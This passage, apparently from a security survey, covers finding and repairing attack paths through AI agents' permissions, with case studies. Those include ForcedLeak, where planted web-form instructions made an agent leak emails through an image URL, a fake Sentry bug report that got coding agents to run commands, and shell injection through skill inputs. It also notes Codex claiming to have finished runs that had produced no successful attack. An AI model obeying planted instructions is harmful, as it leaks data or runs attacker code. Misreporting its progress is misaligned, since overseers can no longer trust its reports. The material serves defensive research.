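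In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that considers more of this context. Before an agent sends information out, changes a record or runs code, the guard checks whether the information may go to that destination and whether anyone has authorised the action. On recruiting tasks with five models, it reduced the share of runs with policy violations from 65.28% to 6.67%. The completion rate for comparable harmless tasks fell only slightly, from 66.67% to 65.00%.

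### Permissions spread over several agents

A dangerous combination can also be split between two agents. Suppose one agent requests confidential files and another decides whether to release them. The requesting agent can't approve anything, and the deciding agent never receives the files, so a review of each agent's permissions finds nothing wrong. But the requesting agent writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads, so anyone who controls the requesting agent can influence the decision.

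Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such cases from the permissions alone. The name adapts *least privilege*, the old principle that an account should have only the permissions it needs. Parisel draws a graph in which one agent can influence another if it can write to something that the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The analysis then looks for three situations:

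- An agent that can approve access is able to influence the agent that would use it.
- An agent that would use the access is able to influence the agent that approves it, as in the example above.
- An agent's own permissions, together with those of every agent it can influence, extend into two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

Almost every agent in a large company might be connected to some other agent, so Parisel keeps only links that span a large enough distance in the organisation. Parisel measures the distance between two resources by finding the smallest unit of the company that contains both and counting how many levels it is below the top. If that number is D, the distance is 1/2^(2D+1) multiplied by a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, which is one level down. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, a finance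 resource and an engineering resource are 1.75 × 1/8 apart, or about 0.22. With the same factor, two resources in different parts of finance are only 1.75 × 1/32 apart, or about 0.05.

A link stays in the graph only if its distance reaches a threshold the company chooses. For agents connected through a shared resource, Parisel uses the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The example sets the threshold at the distance between finance and engineering. An agent that requests payments and an agent that approves them would then have no link if all their permissions were inside finance, so the analysis wouldn't report them, even though companies usually divide this job between two people to keep requesting and approving separate. A lower threshold would include the pair, but it would also add many more links to review.

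The method also requires much less evidence for a link than KnotScryer does. The two agents have to share a resource or a channel, but the permissions that make the link look dangerous may have nothing to do with what passes between them. Parisel accepts this and treats a finding as a reason to review the configuration, not as proof of a working attack. The only demonstration uses an invented company with ten agents, so there is no evidence yet of how many findings a real company would get or how many would be worth reviewing.

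## How often is a reported path real, and how many are missed?

A tool that finds attack paths can report some that no attacker could follow and miss others that would work. Researchers have measured these errors for agents only a few times, mostly on small samples, and they don't all define a real path the same way.

### Three claims in every link

Kapner and colleagues separated three claims about a setting, and a path tool makes all three about every link. For the link between the online shop's agent and its order database, they are:

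- *The setting exists.* The agent's configuration contains a database connection that uses the builder's login.
- *The software gives the setting the assumed meaning.* The agent really does use that login for every query, whoever wrote the message.
- *An attacker could use it in this deployment.* The agent is running, the login still works, and nothing else stops a stranger from getting other people's orders.

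Paths are harder to get right than single settings because all three claims have to hold for every link. If a tool is right about 95% of links and its errors are independent, it will be right about only 77% of five-link paths.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of all 48,682 skills on ClawHub for accidental flaws. Among skills whose outside packages the scanner could identify, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. The researchers then read the code and found that the skill loaded the vulnerable package when it ran in 44.2% of the flagged cases. Input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. A graph that treated every vulnerable package as a step in an attack would be wrong about nearly all of them.

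### How AgentFlow finds links in source code

In an ordinary program, one function calls another by name, and an analysis tool can follow the call. Agent programs are harder to analyse. The developer lists some tools in the agent's definition, and the model decides later whether to use them, so there may be no line of code that calls the tool. *AgentFlow* presents a program of the same name that recovers these links. It has descriptions of 143 constructs from five popular frameworks (libraries for building agents), and it works in four steps:

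1. It finds the code that defines agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules.
2. It traces each name back to its definition. If an agent's tool list includes "send_email", AgentFlow finds where the developer defined that tool and whether it needs approval.
3. It links each agent to its parts, to the tools it can call, and to the data it can exchange with them.
4. It links agents that can hand work to each other, exchange messages or use the same memory.

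In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand over to an operations agent, which can send email through an MCP server. The email tool always requires approval. AgentFlow draws a route from the research agent to the operations agent, then to the approval rule, then to the email tool. It draws a second route for data because the two agents share a memory.

To find risks, AgentFlow searches for an agent that prompt text can reach, that can reach a sensitive tool, and that supplies that tool's inputs. As printed, the search follows a link through an approval rule like any other link, so a tool that needs a person's consent would still count as reachable, even though the graph contains the information needed to treat it differently.

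Wang, Hou and colleagues, who wrote AgentFlow, compared its inventories with those of three other programs on 100 projects.

| Program | Projects analysed | Components listed | Relationships listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFlow | 98 | 2,295 | 1,008 |
| Drako | 100 | 971 | 107 |
| Trusera | 100 | 3,615 | None |
| Cisco | 100 | 141 | 22 |

Trusera's program listed the most components, but most were models, software packages and similar entries. A list without relationships can't be used to find paths. None of Drako's 107 relationships connected an agent to its tools, prompts, model or memory. AgentFlow listed 403 links between agents and tools alone.

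These are counts, though, and a program can raise its count by listing things that aren't there. Two of the researchers checked AgentFlow's inventories against the source code, but the paper gives no error rate for them. It also gives none for a comparison on 60 projects, in which AgentFlow found 738 agents and two other programs found 284 and 149. One of those two failed to analyse 29 of the projects.

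### Auditing the reports

Wang, Hou and colleagues then ran AgentFlow on 5,399 public projects. It reported 4,357 findings in 238 of them (4.4%), about 18 per flagged project. In 129 projects the path ended at a tool that sends something outside, and in 74 it ended at a tool that accesses files.

The rate ranged from 1.1% of projects built with CrewAI to 18.5% of those built with LlamaIndex. CrewAI projects may be safer, but AgentFlow may also be missing more in them because it has descriptions of only 15 CrewAI constructs, the fewest for any of the five frameworks.

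Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 sampled reports and judged 73 correct. Of the 27 errors, 25 had a valid route for the data but a less harmful endpoint than AgentFlow had assumed:

- 13 involved local files that the tool couldn't change or delete.
- 7 involved database queries that could only read.
- 5 involved calculators that couldn't run general code.

The calculators are clearly false alarms. Whether the others are real depends on what else the agent can do. The online shop's database query only reads data, and the attack works because the agent can then email the results to a stranger. If all 25 counted as real, AgentFlow's precision would be 98% instead of 73%, with no change to the program. A company therefore needs to know its tool's definition of harmful before it can interpret a precision figure. The researchers judged the reports by reading code, so even the 73 they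 counted as real aren't demonstrated attacks on running agents.

In a check of 100 agents that had privileged tools but no AgentFlow report, nine had risks that AgentFlow had missed. Most of the causes were code that AgentFlow didn't recognise, such as a developer's own wrapper around a command, or tools that the program attaches only while it runs.

The two samples can't show whether AgentFlow finds most of the risks, even when combined, because that depends on how many unflagged agents there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool flags 1,000 agents and 73% of the reports are correct, so it has found 730 risky agents. Suppose also that 9% of the unflagged agents with privileged tools are risky. If there are 1,000 of these unflagged agents, the tool has missed 90 risky ones and found 89% of the risky agents in the two groups. If there are 10,000, it has missed 900 and found only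 45%.

| Unflagged agents with privileged tools | Risky agents missed | Share of risky agents found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90 | 89% |
| 5,000 | 450 | 62% |
| 20,000 | 1,800 | 29% |

The audit results are the same in every row. Wang, Hou and colleagues don't report how many unflagged agents with privileged tools their projects contain, so nobody can tell which row is closest. The samples also count different things, since one agent can produce many reports. Nine in 100 is a rough figure too, because a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%.

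### Six alerts and no confirmed path

An exploratory graph rule did much worse in Kapner and colleagues' study of coding-agent repositories. The rule followed explicit calls between components to find routes from a credential to the network that an attacker could use to steal the credential. It flagged six repositories, but none had such a route. In one, the scanner misclassified token-counting code as code that reads a credential, presumably because "token" can mean either a piece of text or a kind of login. The other five used a key with the service that issued it.

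Normal use of a key involves reading it and then contacting the service over the network, which is the same pattern the rule looked for. To support a claim of theft, a graph has to show that the key itself can go somewhere it shouldn't. AgentFlow's search comes closer to this because it requires the agent both to be able to call the tool and to supply its inputs.

Six alerts are too few to establish much about the rule's accuracy. A rule that was right a third of the time would have about a 9% chance of producing six false alarms in a row. Kapner and colleagues also didn't measure how many real routes the rule missed.

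### Testing against known vulnerabilities

Missed paths are easier to measure when the real ones are already known. For *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 72 vulnerabilities that others had disclosed in 12 open-source agent projects. They built a system of two language-model agents. One reads a project's code and lists possible attack paths, and the other tries those attacks on an isolated copy of the software.

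The code-reading agent recovered 71.8% of the known paths on average. It found 74.6% of those that started at an interface the attacker could use directly, such as an API, but only 59.0% of those that started in outside material the targeted agent would read later, such as a document. The shop's hostile email belongs to this harder group, which had just 13 cases. Often the difficulty lay in establishing that the entry point could influence the dangerous operation, rather than in finding either one.

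These figures could be too high for ordinary use, because the set contains only vulnerabilities that people had already found. The model might also have been trained on some of them. To test how much the agent relied on familiar names, Liang and colleagues renamed the functions and variables, removed the comments and moved files in 20 cases. The recovery rate fell slightly, from 71.7% to 68.3%. Many of the 72 vulnerabilities are ordinary software flaws, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a tool would find attack paths created by configuration settings.

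False alarms got much less attention. Liang and colleagues checked every candidate path in only one project, which had five. Two were valid vulnerabilities of the type they were looking for, one was a different security problem, and two were false alarms. The system also found eight vulnerabilities outside the set of 72, so a reference set can be incomplete.

### Every possible link, or only confirmed ones?

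AgentFlow includes every link that the program's structure allows, whether or not the model ever uses it, while BloodHound's extension leaves out changes of login that it can't confirm. The right choice depends on how the company will use the graph.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether strangers can reach its order database. A graph of confirmed links can show that they can, but if it shows no path, there may still be one through a link that the tool couldn't verify. The absence of a path is better evidence in a graph of all possible links. However, the paths in that graph are less likely to be real, and there may be too many to review.

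Even a graph built to include every possible link will miss some. AgentFlow allows for uncertainty about what the model will do, but it can't add a link for a home-made wrapper that it doesn't recognise. A tool could keep both confirmed and possible links and label each one. The security team could then start with paths made entirely of confirmed links, and treat a part of the system as unreachable only if no path reached it, even through possible links.

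### Links that depend on a model

When an attack path requires a model to follow a planted instruction, the model may do so on one attempt and refuse on the next. In the KnotScryer tests by Li, Fu and colleagues, the share of chains that worked varied widely with the model and framework. Permission checks are more predictable. When the cloud engineer's agent logs in to Azure, Azure checks the engineer's role and gives the same result until somebody changes the permissions.

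The agent's standing instructions and the wording of the attack can also change the result. A company might open or close a path by switching models, without changing any permissions. If the provider updates the model without changing its name, the update may not appear in the agent's settings. A test result should record at least the model version, the framework and the instructions, so that the company knows when to repeat the test.

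A model can also reach the predicted outcome by an unexpected route. Li, Guo and colleagues tested 200 flagged skills with a live agent. Their example of an attack uses a travel skill whose instructions tell the agent to start it with a command that includes a city name. The attacker writes a web page in which the "city" contains another command. The agent copies this text into the command line, and the shell, the program that interprets commands, runs the attacker's command before the skill starts.

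The agent ran the attacker's command in 48.5% of the flagged skills, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%, so fixing the skills would not have stopped most of these attacks. The researchers recommend that agent software stop passing a skill's inputs through a shell, which would block the more common route for every skill.

Flaws in the skills' own code looked much easier to exploit in a separate sandbox test, where 21 of 22 were successfully exploited. The samples differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. The sandbox test also delivered the hostile input straight to the skill. A live agent has to pass that input on in a usable form, and the shell may act on it before it reaches the skill.

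### Checking a path by replaying or running it

Replaying a path through the graph, as KnotScryer does with its markers, is the easiest check. It can reveal links that don't join up as the search assumed, but not errors in the graph itself.

Running the agent in a sandbox can catch such mistakes. For the online shop, a tester could copy the agent, give the copy a database of invented orders with a unique address in one of them, and email the copy a hostile message. If the address then arrived in the tester's mailbox, the path would be real, at least for that copy. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) similarly uses unique fake secrets to test skills suspected of being malicious. It records what the agent and its tools do, compares this with the route that the code analysis predicted, and applies fixed rules to decide whether the events confirm the finding.

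The agent's own judgment isn't a good substitute for those rules. Liang and colleagues also gave their 72 cases to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, three times each. In 92 of the 216 runs, Codex said it had finished but hadn't produced a successful attack. A separate program checked whether each attack had worked, so these runs didn't count as successes.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a path is absent than a successful attack is that the path exists. Liang and colleagues' attacking agent failed on 12.0% of 72 real vulnerabilities, even with a full description of the flaw. For attacks through outside material, it failed on 28.2%. *From Instructions to Exploits* therefore doesn't treat a refusal or an incomplete run as evidence that the path is absent.

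Repeating a test lowers the chance of missing a real path, but slowly. If a hostile message works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. It takes 29 attempts to get that below 5%, and those attempts test only one wording of the message.

Some paths may never run in a sandbox. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) also tests suspicious skills, but it has an agent choose which permitted actions to try, so two runs of the same skill can produce different evidence. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file in these skills mentions the script, so the sandbox never ran it. A scanner that read every file could have found it.

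The copy can also differ from the real agent. If the tester gives the copy a login with fewer permissions, the attack may fail in the sandbox but work in the shop. If the copy lacks a filter that the real agent has, the reverse could happen.

### Error rates in cloud permissions and networks

Tools for finding paths through cloud permissions are older, and their task is in one way easier because Amazon documents what each permission allows, so no link in a path depends on how a model responds. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023, since revised with newer tests) compared four tools that look for *privilege escalation*, in which somebody with limited permissions uses them to gain more. For example, an employee might be allowed to change a program that runs with an administrator's permissions. The table gives the share of known escalations that each tool missed.

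| Tool | 500 generated cases | 31 public cases | 2 real company cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | Both missed |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | Both missed |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | Both missed |
| TAC | 0% | 0% | Neither missed |

Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for a fixed list of known patterns, and PMapper follows only some of the ways one account can gain another's permissions. The two real cases needed five or more steps across several kinds of permission. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but a tool that does fairly well on short textbook paths could do badly on long ones.

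TAC's perfect score needs some caution because the researchers built the tool from Amazon's documentation and published attack methods, then used much of the same material to generate the 500 test cases. The public and real cases are more independent, but the public ones average only two accounts or other entities each.

Hu and Khurshid credit all four tools with perfect precision "by construction", because each reports an escalation only when every step is a documented action that the configuration permits. They infer this precision from how the tools work rather than measuring it. Every test case contained a real escalation, so the experiment could not show whether the tools raise false alarms on safe configurations. The argument also covers only the first two claims about a link, that the permission is real and that it means what the tool assumes. An attacker may still be unable to use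 the permission because of a restriction elsewhere, such as a network block.

Sommestad and Sandström tested all three claims together. They built networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines, and used MulVAL to predict which machines an attacker could compromise. Two teams then spent two days trying to break in. The teams compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had predicted were impossible to compromise, more than three times their success rate against machines it had marked as possible. The 29% are definite misses, but the machines marked as possible that the teams didn't compromise aren't necessarily false alarms, since the teams might have got into more of them with another week.

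## Which fault should be fixed first?

Even if every path that a tool reports is real, the company has to decide what to repair first. Most teams start with the faults labeled most severe. A checklist scanner labels each fault high, medium or low according to how bad that kind of fault usually is. The label doesn't reflect what the fault connects to, and it stays the same even when another repair makes the fault useless to an attacker.

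With a graph, a tool can delete each fault in turn, search again and count how many paths have gone.

### Twelve paths through one shop

Suppose the online shop has grown, and customers can now write to the support mailbox, a chat window on the website or a returns form. The support agent and a new returns agent read messages from all three. Both agents use the same login, which opens two data stores, the order database and the loyalty accounts. Each attack path runs from an entry point through an agent and the login to a data store, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 12 paths.

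The costs below are invented, and they include the value of whatever the shop loses by making the repair.

| Repair | Paths removed | Cost in days of work | What a stranger can still reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the website chat | 4 | 1 | Both stores |
| Remove the returns agent | 6 | 3 | Both stores |
| Stop the login opening the loyalty accounts | 6 | 4 | The order database |
| Replace the shared login with each customer's own | 12 | 10 | Neither store |

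The last repair removes all 12 paths only if customers' own logins don't give access to the stores. It is the most burdensome repair because every customer would have to sign in with an account.

A severity list might well put the three entry points first, because strangers can use them, and the shared login lower. Fixing the shared login removes the most attack paths, but closing the chat removes the most per day of work.

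If the shop has only four days for repairs, it could close the chat and remove the returns agent. This removes 8 paths rather than 10, because two paths run through both, so a tool has to recount the paths after each repair. The shop could instead use the four days to fix the loyalty accounts, which removes only 6 paths but stops attackers from reaching one of the two stores. This is probably the better choice, because an attacker needs only one path and the first plan leaves both stores open. A tool could also give more weight to paths that reach valuable data or are more likely to succeed, though success scores like ATAG's are unreliable.

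### The cheapest complete repair

A *cut* is a set of repairs that leaves no path at all, and a *minimum cut* is the cheapest one. In the shop, every entry point leads to both agents and the login opens both stores, so a cut has to deal completely with one of these four groups:

| Cut | Cost in days |
| --- | --- |
| Close the chat (1), the returns form (2) and the mailbox (40) | 43 |
| Remove the returns agent (3) and the support agent (20) | 23 |
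| Replace the shared login | 10 |
| Stop the login opening the loyalty accounts (4) and the orders (25) | 29 |

The login is the minimum cut. But if few customers have accounts and replacing the login would take 30 days, the easiest cut is to remove both agents. That would block this attack, but the shop would have to answer its email by hand again.

For a graph like this one, a program can find the minimum cut quickly, without trying every combination of repairs. It treats each repair's cost as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from the entry points to the stores, which equals the cost of the minimum cut.

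The original work on minimum-cost hardening dates from 2003, when Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, went from listing attack paths to computing sets of repairs that guarantee the safety of chosen resources. Their repairs change a network's initial conditions. This matters because an administrator can't directly switch off an intermediate result such as "the attacker can instruct the agent", only the settings that lead to it. For the shop, the settings that allow an attack are:

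(mailbox or chat or form) and (support agent or returns agent) and (shared login) and (orders or loyalty accounts)

Multiplying this out gives the 12 paths. Making any one bracket false stops all of them, which gives the four cuts directly.

### Steps that need several conditions

The problem becomes harder when a step needs two things that the attacker gets by separate routes. Suppose the shop's refund tool pays out only if a request includes an order number and an approval code. The attacker can get the number through the support agent and the code through an agent that staff use. Blocking the first route takes 3 days and blocking the second takes 8. Blocking either one prevents the refund, so the shop should block the first. An ordinary minimum-cut program would treat the two as alternative routes and select both, which would take 11 days.

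The right answer is obvious here, but in a large graph the same condition may be part of many attacks, and the best repair for one attack depends on what the company does about the others. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019), which looks for the critical components of industrial control systems, notes that the minimum-cut problem is NP-complete on graphs that mix "and" with "or". This means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper uses general-purpose solvers for logical constraints.

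Repairs that each stop several attacks cause similar trouble. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, proved that finding the fewest kinds of attack step to block is also NP-complete. They offer a *greedy* method, with a proven limit on how far it can be from the best answer. A greedy method repeatedly picks whatever stops the most remaining attacks. Suppose there are six attacks:

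- Repair X stops attacks 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Repair Y stops attacks 1, 2 and 5.
- Repair Z stops attacks 3, 4 and 6.

A greedy program picks X first and then still needs both Y and Z. Y and Z alone would have stopped all six.

Ranking repairs by how much they reduce a skilled attacker's chances can be hard too. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) proves that mixing "and" with "or" in an attack graph makes it hard even to compute the best result an attacker could achieve by adapting to each success or failure.

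### When the graph omits a path

A minimum cut covers only the paths in the graph. Suppose somebody pasted a database key into the support agent's instructions and the scanner missed it. The key adds three paths to the order database, one from each entry point, and none of them uses the shared login. After the shop spends its 10 days replacing the login, the tool reports no paths, but a stranger can still get the orders.

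Removing both agents would have closed the three hidden paths as well. The cheaper repair failed because the graph was incomplete around the login. Minimum cuts are prone to this because a missing link makes part of the graph look cheaper to cut than it is. If the shop knows its entry points better than its stored keys, it has a reason to pay more for a cut at the entry points. It should also repeat the original attack after the repair, because a new search of the same incomplete graph would find nothing.

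### Heat-ray

Finding a minimum cut requires a list of things to protect and a cost for every repair, and large companies often have neither. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a system built at Microsoft for this situation. It deals with attackers who take over one computer, use the accounts logged in there to take over others, and repeat. An agent that stores the login of someone with broad access creates much the same danger as a computer where that person has logged in.

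Heat-ray's graph connects machines, accounts and groups of accounts. Because an attack could start at any machine and compromise any number of ordinary desktops, Heat-ray looks for a *sparsest cut*, a small set of links whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. Roughly, it minimises the cost of removing the links divided by the number of pairs of machines this separates. A repair that costs 5 and separates 1,000 pairs is therefore preferred to one that costs 1 and separates 10. Finding the exact minimum would take far too long, so Heat-ray samples 1,000 starting points and favours links that lie on many of the shortest paths.

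Heat-ray learns the costs from an administrator's decisions. At first, every link has the same cost. If the administrator rejects a proposed repair, Heat-ray infers that the repair's cost exceeds its benefit and raises its estimates for similar links. It judges similarity by how many accounts, groups and machines surround each link.

Dunagan and colleagues tested it on 8.5 days of data from an organisation with 197,631 machines and about 4.5 million links. Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, 981 gave an attacker a way to reach more than 1,000 others. After one round of repairs, 453 still did, and after ten rounds, 41 did. Many of the early repairs removed administrative rights from groups with thousands of members, or changed scripts that logged in everywhere with a powerful account.

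They also compared Heat-ray with simpler rankings that consider only a group's or an account's immediate connections.

| Method of choosing repairs | Machines, out of 1,000, from which an attacker could still reach over 1,000 others |
| --- | --- |
| No repairs | 981 |
| Restrict where powerful accounts log in | 776 |
| Remove the rights of large, powerful groups | 503 |
| Both of these | 240 |
| Heat-ray | 41 |

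This is good evidence that the wider graph helps choose repairs, although Heat-ray made 9,000 proposals and the combined method only 6,000. Also, none of the simpler methods was a severity rating.

Dunagan and colleagues calculated the 96% drop by deleting links from a March 2007 snapshot. They didn't measure the network after real repairs. They counted 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals as practical, using guidelines they had developed after working with administrators. The exercise took less than three hours, or about a second per proposal, which is too short to ask anyone whether they still need their access. Administrators confirmed that the links they removed had existed, but this can't reveal links missing from the data.

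A large attack is still possible from the remaining 41 machines, and an attacker who took over 20 machines at random would have about a 57% chance of getting at least one of them.

### SPEAR

Heat-ray learns how burdensome each repair is, whereas SPEAR leaves that judgement to the administrator. Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPEAR* that people are bad at estimating this burden in advance, so a tool should offer several different sets of repairs. SPEAR gives every change a weight of 1 and searches for small sets that work, discarding any set that only adds changes to one it has already found.

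SPEAR also discards any repair that cuts off a service people need. If the online shop required that customers could still ask an agent about a parcel, SPEAR's approach would rule out removing both agents, however easy that was. Unlike MulVAL, it allows for attackers who lose access they once had, which could suit agents that start each task afresh.

On a test network of six servers, SPEAR found 21 attack paths to the administrative server. It then found four pairs of changes that each closed all 21 paths and left the server reachable for normal work. One pair was to upgrade a monitoring program called Ganglia and change a component of the Apache web server. All four pairs seem to disable the same two flaws, one in Ganglia and one in Apache, so the choice between them is narrow. Some of the changes are also to a function or source file inside Ganglia, and an administrator would normally make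 those by upgrading the program.

SPEAR can also look for repairs that make the shortest attack longer. In one test, a single change lengthened it from 3 steps to 5. This is a weaker result because an attacker can still get in.

Podder and colleagues say the method scales to real networks, but their largest test had 30 nodes. In that test, finding two sets of repairs took 28 minutes on average, with wide variation. They did not study how administrators use the suggestions, leaving that to future work.

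### Do 2% of exposures matter most?

Vendors often say that companies can close most of the routes to their critical assets by fixing a tiny share of their exposures. The best-known figure comes from *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023), a report by XM Cyber, a security company that sells a tool for finding those routes. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed XM Cyber's 2022 assessments of its own customers for the report. The typical organisation had 11,000 exposures, of which about 200, or 2%, were on *choke points*, where several attack paths meet on the way to critical assets.

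An exposure in this count is one attack technique paired with one thing it works on, such as an account or a server. The percentage therefore depends heavily on what else the tool counts. In the online shop, the shared login is one of eight items in the graph, or 12.5%. If the tool also listed 92 dormant agents that an attacker couldn't use to reach anything else, the login would be only 1% of the total but just as important.

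The report also doesn't show how many paths would disappear if a company fixed the 2%. Several paths meet at a choke point, but others may go around it. About 75% of exposures were dead ends, and the report doesn't clearly account for the roughly 23% that were neither dead ends nor on choke points. XM Cyber (2023) still said in a press release that fixing the 2% could eliminate nearly all attack paths to critical assets. SecurityWeek's *Most Attack Paths Are Dead Ends, but 2% Lead to Critical Assets* gave the figure as 2% of attack paths rather than 2% of exposures.

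XM Cyber's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2024) covers assessments from 2023 and puts the typical ratio at 1.5%. The ratio was 0.33% among organisations with the best security scores and 7.7% among those with the worst. That gap is weak evidence that removing choke points makes a company safer, because XM Cyber calculates the scores from the number and complexity of paths to critical assets. XM Cyber also promises a "98% reduction in effort", which would follow only if every exposure took the same work to fix, but in the shop, replacing the login takes ten times as long as closing the chat.

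Neither edition tracks which paths remained after companies repaired their choke points. The 2023 edition includes figures on repair speed, but they come from another company, Kenna Security, and cover only software vulnerabilities. About 40% of these vulnerabilities were still open after a month.

The general idea is plausible, since Heat-ray's first round of repairs more than halved the number of dangerous starting points. But both sets of figures come from company networks and cloud systems. XM Cyber now offers the same kind of ranking for AI agents and MCP servers, though its *Safely Adopt AI Without Introducing Risk* gives no figure for how many of their exposures are on choke points.

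## Would a posture tool have seen the path in known agent incidents?

XM Cyber's figures describe paths that a tool found. We can also judge such tools by taking attacks that worked and asking whether a tool could have found the path beforehand. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to try this. Criminals stole data in only one of them. Three are demonstrations by security researchers, and the fifth is mainly a count of agents that strangers could reach over the internet.

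This section generously assumes a tool that can read every setting the customer can, uses each product's documentation to determine how it works, and treats any text an agent reads as a possible instruction. Nobody appears to have run such a tool on the affected systems before the incidents, so the answers are inferences from what the settings contained.

### Drift: the stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection used an OAuth token, a stored credential that lets one program use another without a person logging in.

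In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems by posing as the Drift app. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, dates it from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the records, listed recently active users and requested up to 10,000 support cases in a single query. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

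This was a real attack on an agent's permissions, but the agent itself did nothing. The attackers didn't need a prompt injection because the token worked without Drift.

A customer could see part of the path. Drift's administration page listed its integrations, so a tool could have recorded that anyone holding Drift's token could read the customer's support cases. The customer could not see how somebody might get the token from Salesloft, and Larsen and colleagues don't explain how the attackers got it. The supplier's blueprint in Entra has the same problem, since another company holds the credential that matters.

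A checklist rule that flags outside applications with wide access to customer records would have given much the same warning as a graph. Path analysis could have added a warning about the second stage of the attack if a scan had found an Amazon key pasted into a support case. The graph could then have linked Drift's token to the customer's Amazon account, which would have made a routine finding urgent. That scan has to read the company's data as well as its settings. Larsen and colleagues recommended such scans to the victims afterwards.

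The settings did limit the damage in one part of the attack. On 9 August the attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Within each company, they could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

### ForcedLeak: a way out that wasn't a tool

In the ForcedLeak demonstration, researchers from Noma Security tricked an agent on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website that anyone can fill in, and saves each entry as a lead, meaning a possible customer.

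The researchers put instructions in a form entry, and Willison reproduces them in *ForcedLeak*. The instructions begin with harmless questions, including what colour red and yellow make, then ask for the leads' email addresses and tell the agent to put the answer in the web address of an image. When an employee asked the agent about the lead from that form entry, it followed the instructions. Loading the image sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

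Salesforce defended against this by listing the sites from which its pages could load images. But the registration for one listed site, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, anybody could buy the name for $5. Noma told Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, that the theft would have been impossible without the discovery of the expired registration.

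Most of the attack path was visible in the settings. A posture tool could have detected that the public form was on, that the agent read the leads, and that it could look up other leads. The route the data took out would have been harder to detect. An inventory of the agent's tools might have listed nothing that sends data, because the data left when a page displayed the agent's answer.

A graph would therefore need a rule that displaying an image can send data to the image's owner, and another for which owners count as trusted. If every site on Salesforce's list counted as trusted, the tool would have reported no path. If none did, it would have reported a path for every customer with the same features, even after the domain was secured again.

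A much simpler rule, flagging any site on the list whose registration has lapsed, would have found the decisive fault. Only Salesforce could have corrected the list, but a customer who spotted the problem could have turned off the form or kept the agent away from leads.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* says that Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce deployed a fix on 8 September. The fix stops agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list, and Salesforce also took back the expired domain. The model can still follow a stranger's instruction, so the protection again depends on keeping a list accurate. Hackread reports that the flaw affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, but there is no count of them.

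### A fake bug report in Sentry

Software developers use Sentry to collect error reports from their websites and apps. Each project has a key that lets the website send reports. Any visitor can copy the key from the website's public code. Sentry intends this because the key doesn't let anyone read data.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) demonstrates what an attacker can do with that key:

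1. The attacker copies the key and sends Sentry a false error report. The report contains a section headed "Resolution", formatted like Sentry's own advice, with a command to run.
2. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
3. The agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent runs the command on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions.

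In the demonstration, the command downloaded a harmless package that Tenet controlled. A criminal's package could have taken the developer's passwords and cloud keys.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys accepted false reports. This figure counts only entry points, because the attack also needs a developer whose agent reads Sentry and can run commands. The number of organisations where agents ran Tenet's package is a better measure, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* puts it at more than 100. The Hacker News (2026) gives a success rate of 85%. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even after being told to ignore untrusted data.

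The company's settings contain three of the four facts a graph would need. The agent's configuration file lists the Sentry server, its approval rules show whether it can run commands without asking, and the commands run under the developer's account. The fourth fact, that strangers can write Sentry reports, is in Sentry's documentation rather than in any setting, so somebody would have to add it to the tool by hand. A person also has to decide, for every other service that agents read, whether its contents come only from colleagues or from anyone.

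A tool that has that fact can find the path with the same kind of rules as for the online shop. Otherwise, Sentry looks like a private internal system, and the graph would show no way for an attacker to get in.

A rule with two conditions would also work here, flagging any agent that reads material from outsiders and can run commands without approval, much like Defender's recommendation on MCP actions. But it needs the same fact about Sentry. A rule that flags every MCP server would have caught the agent without that fact, but it would also have flagged every other agent that uses MCP.

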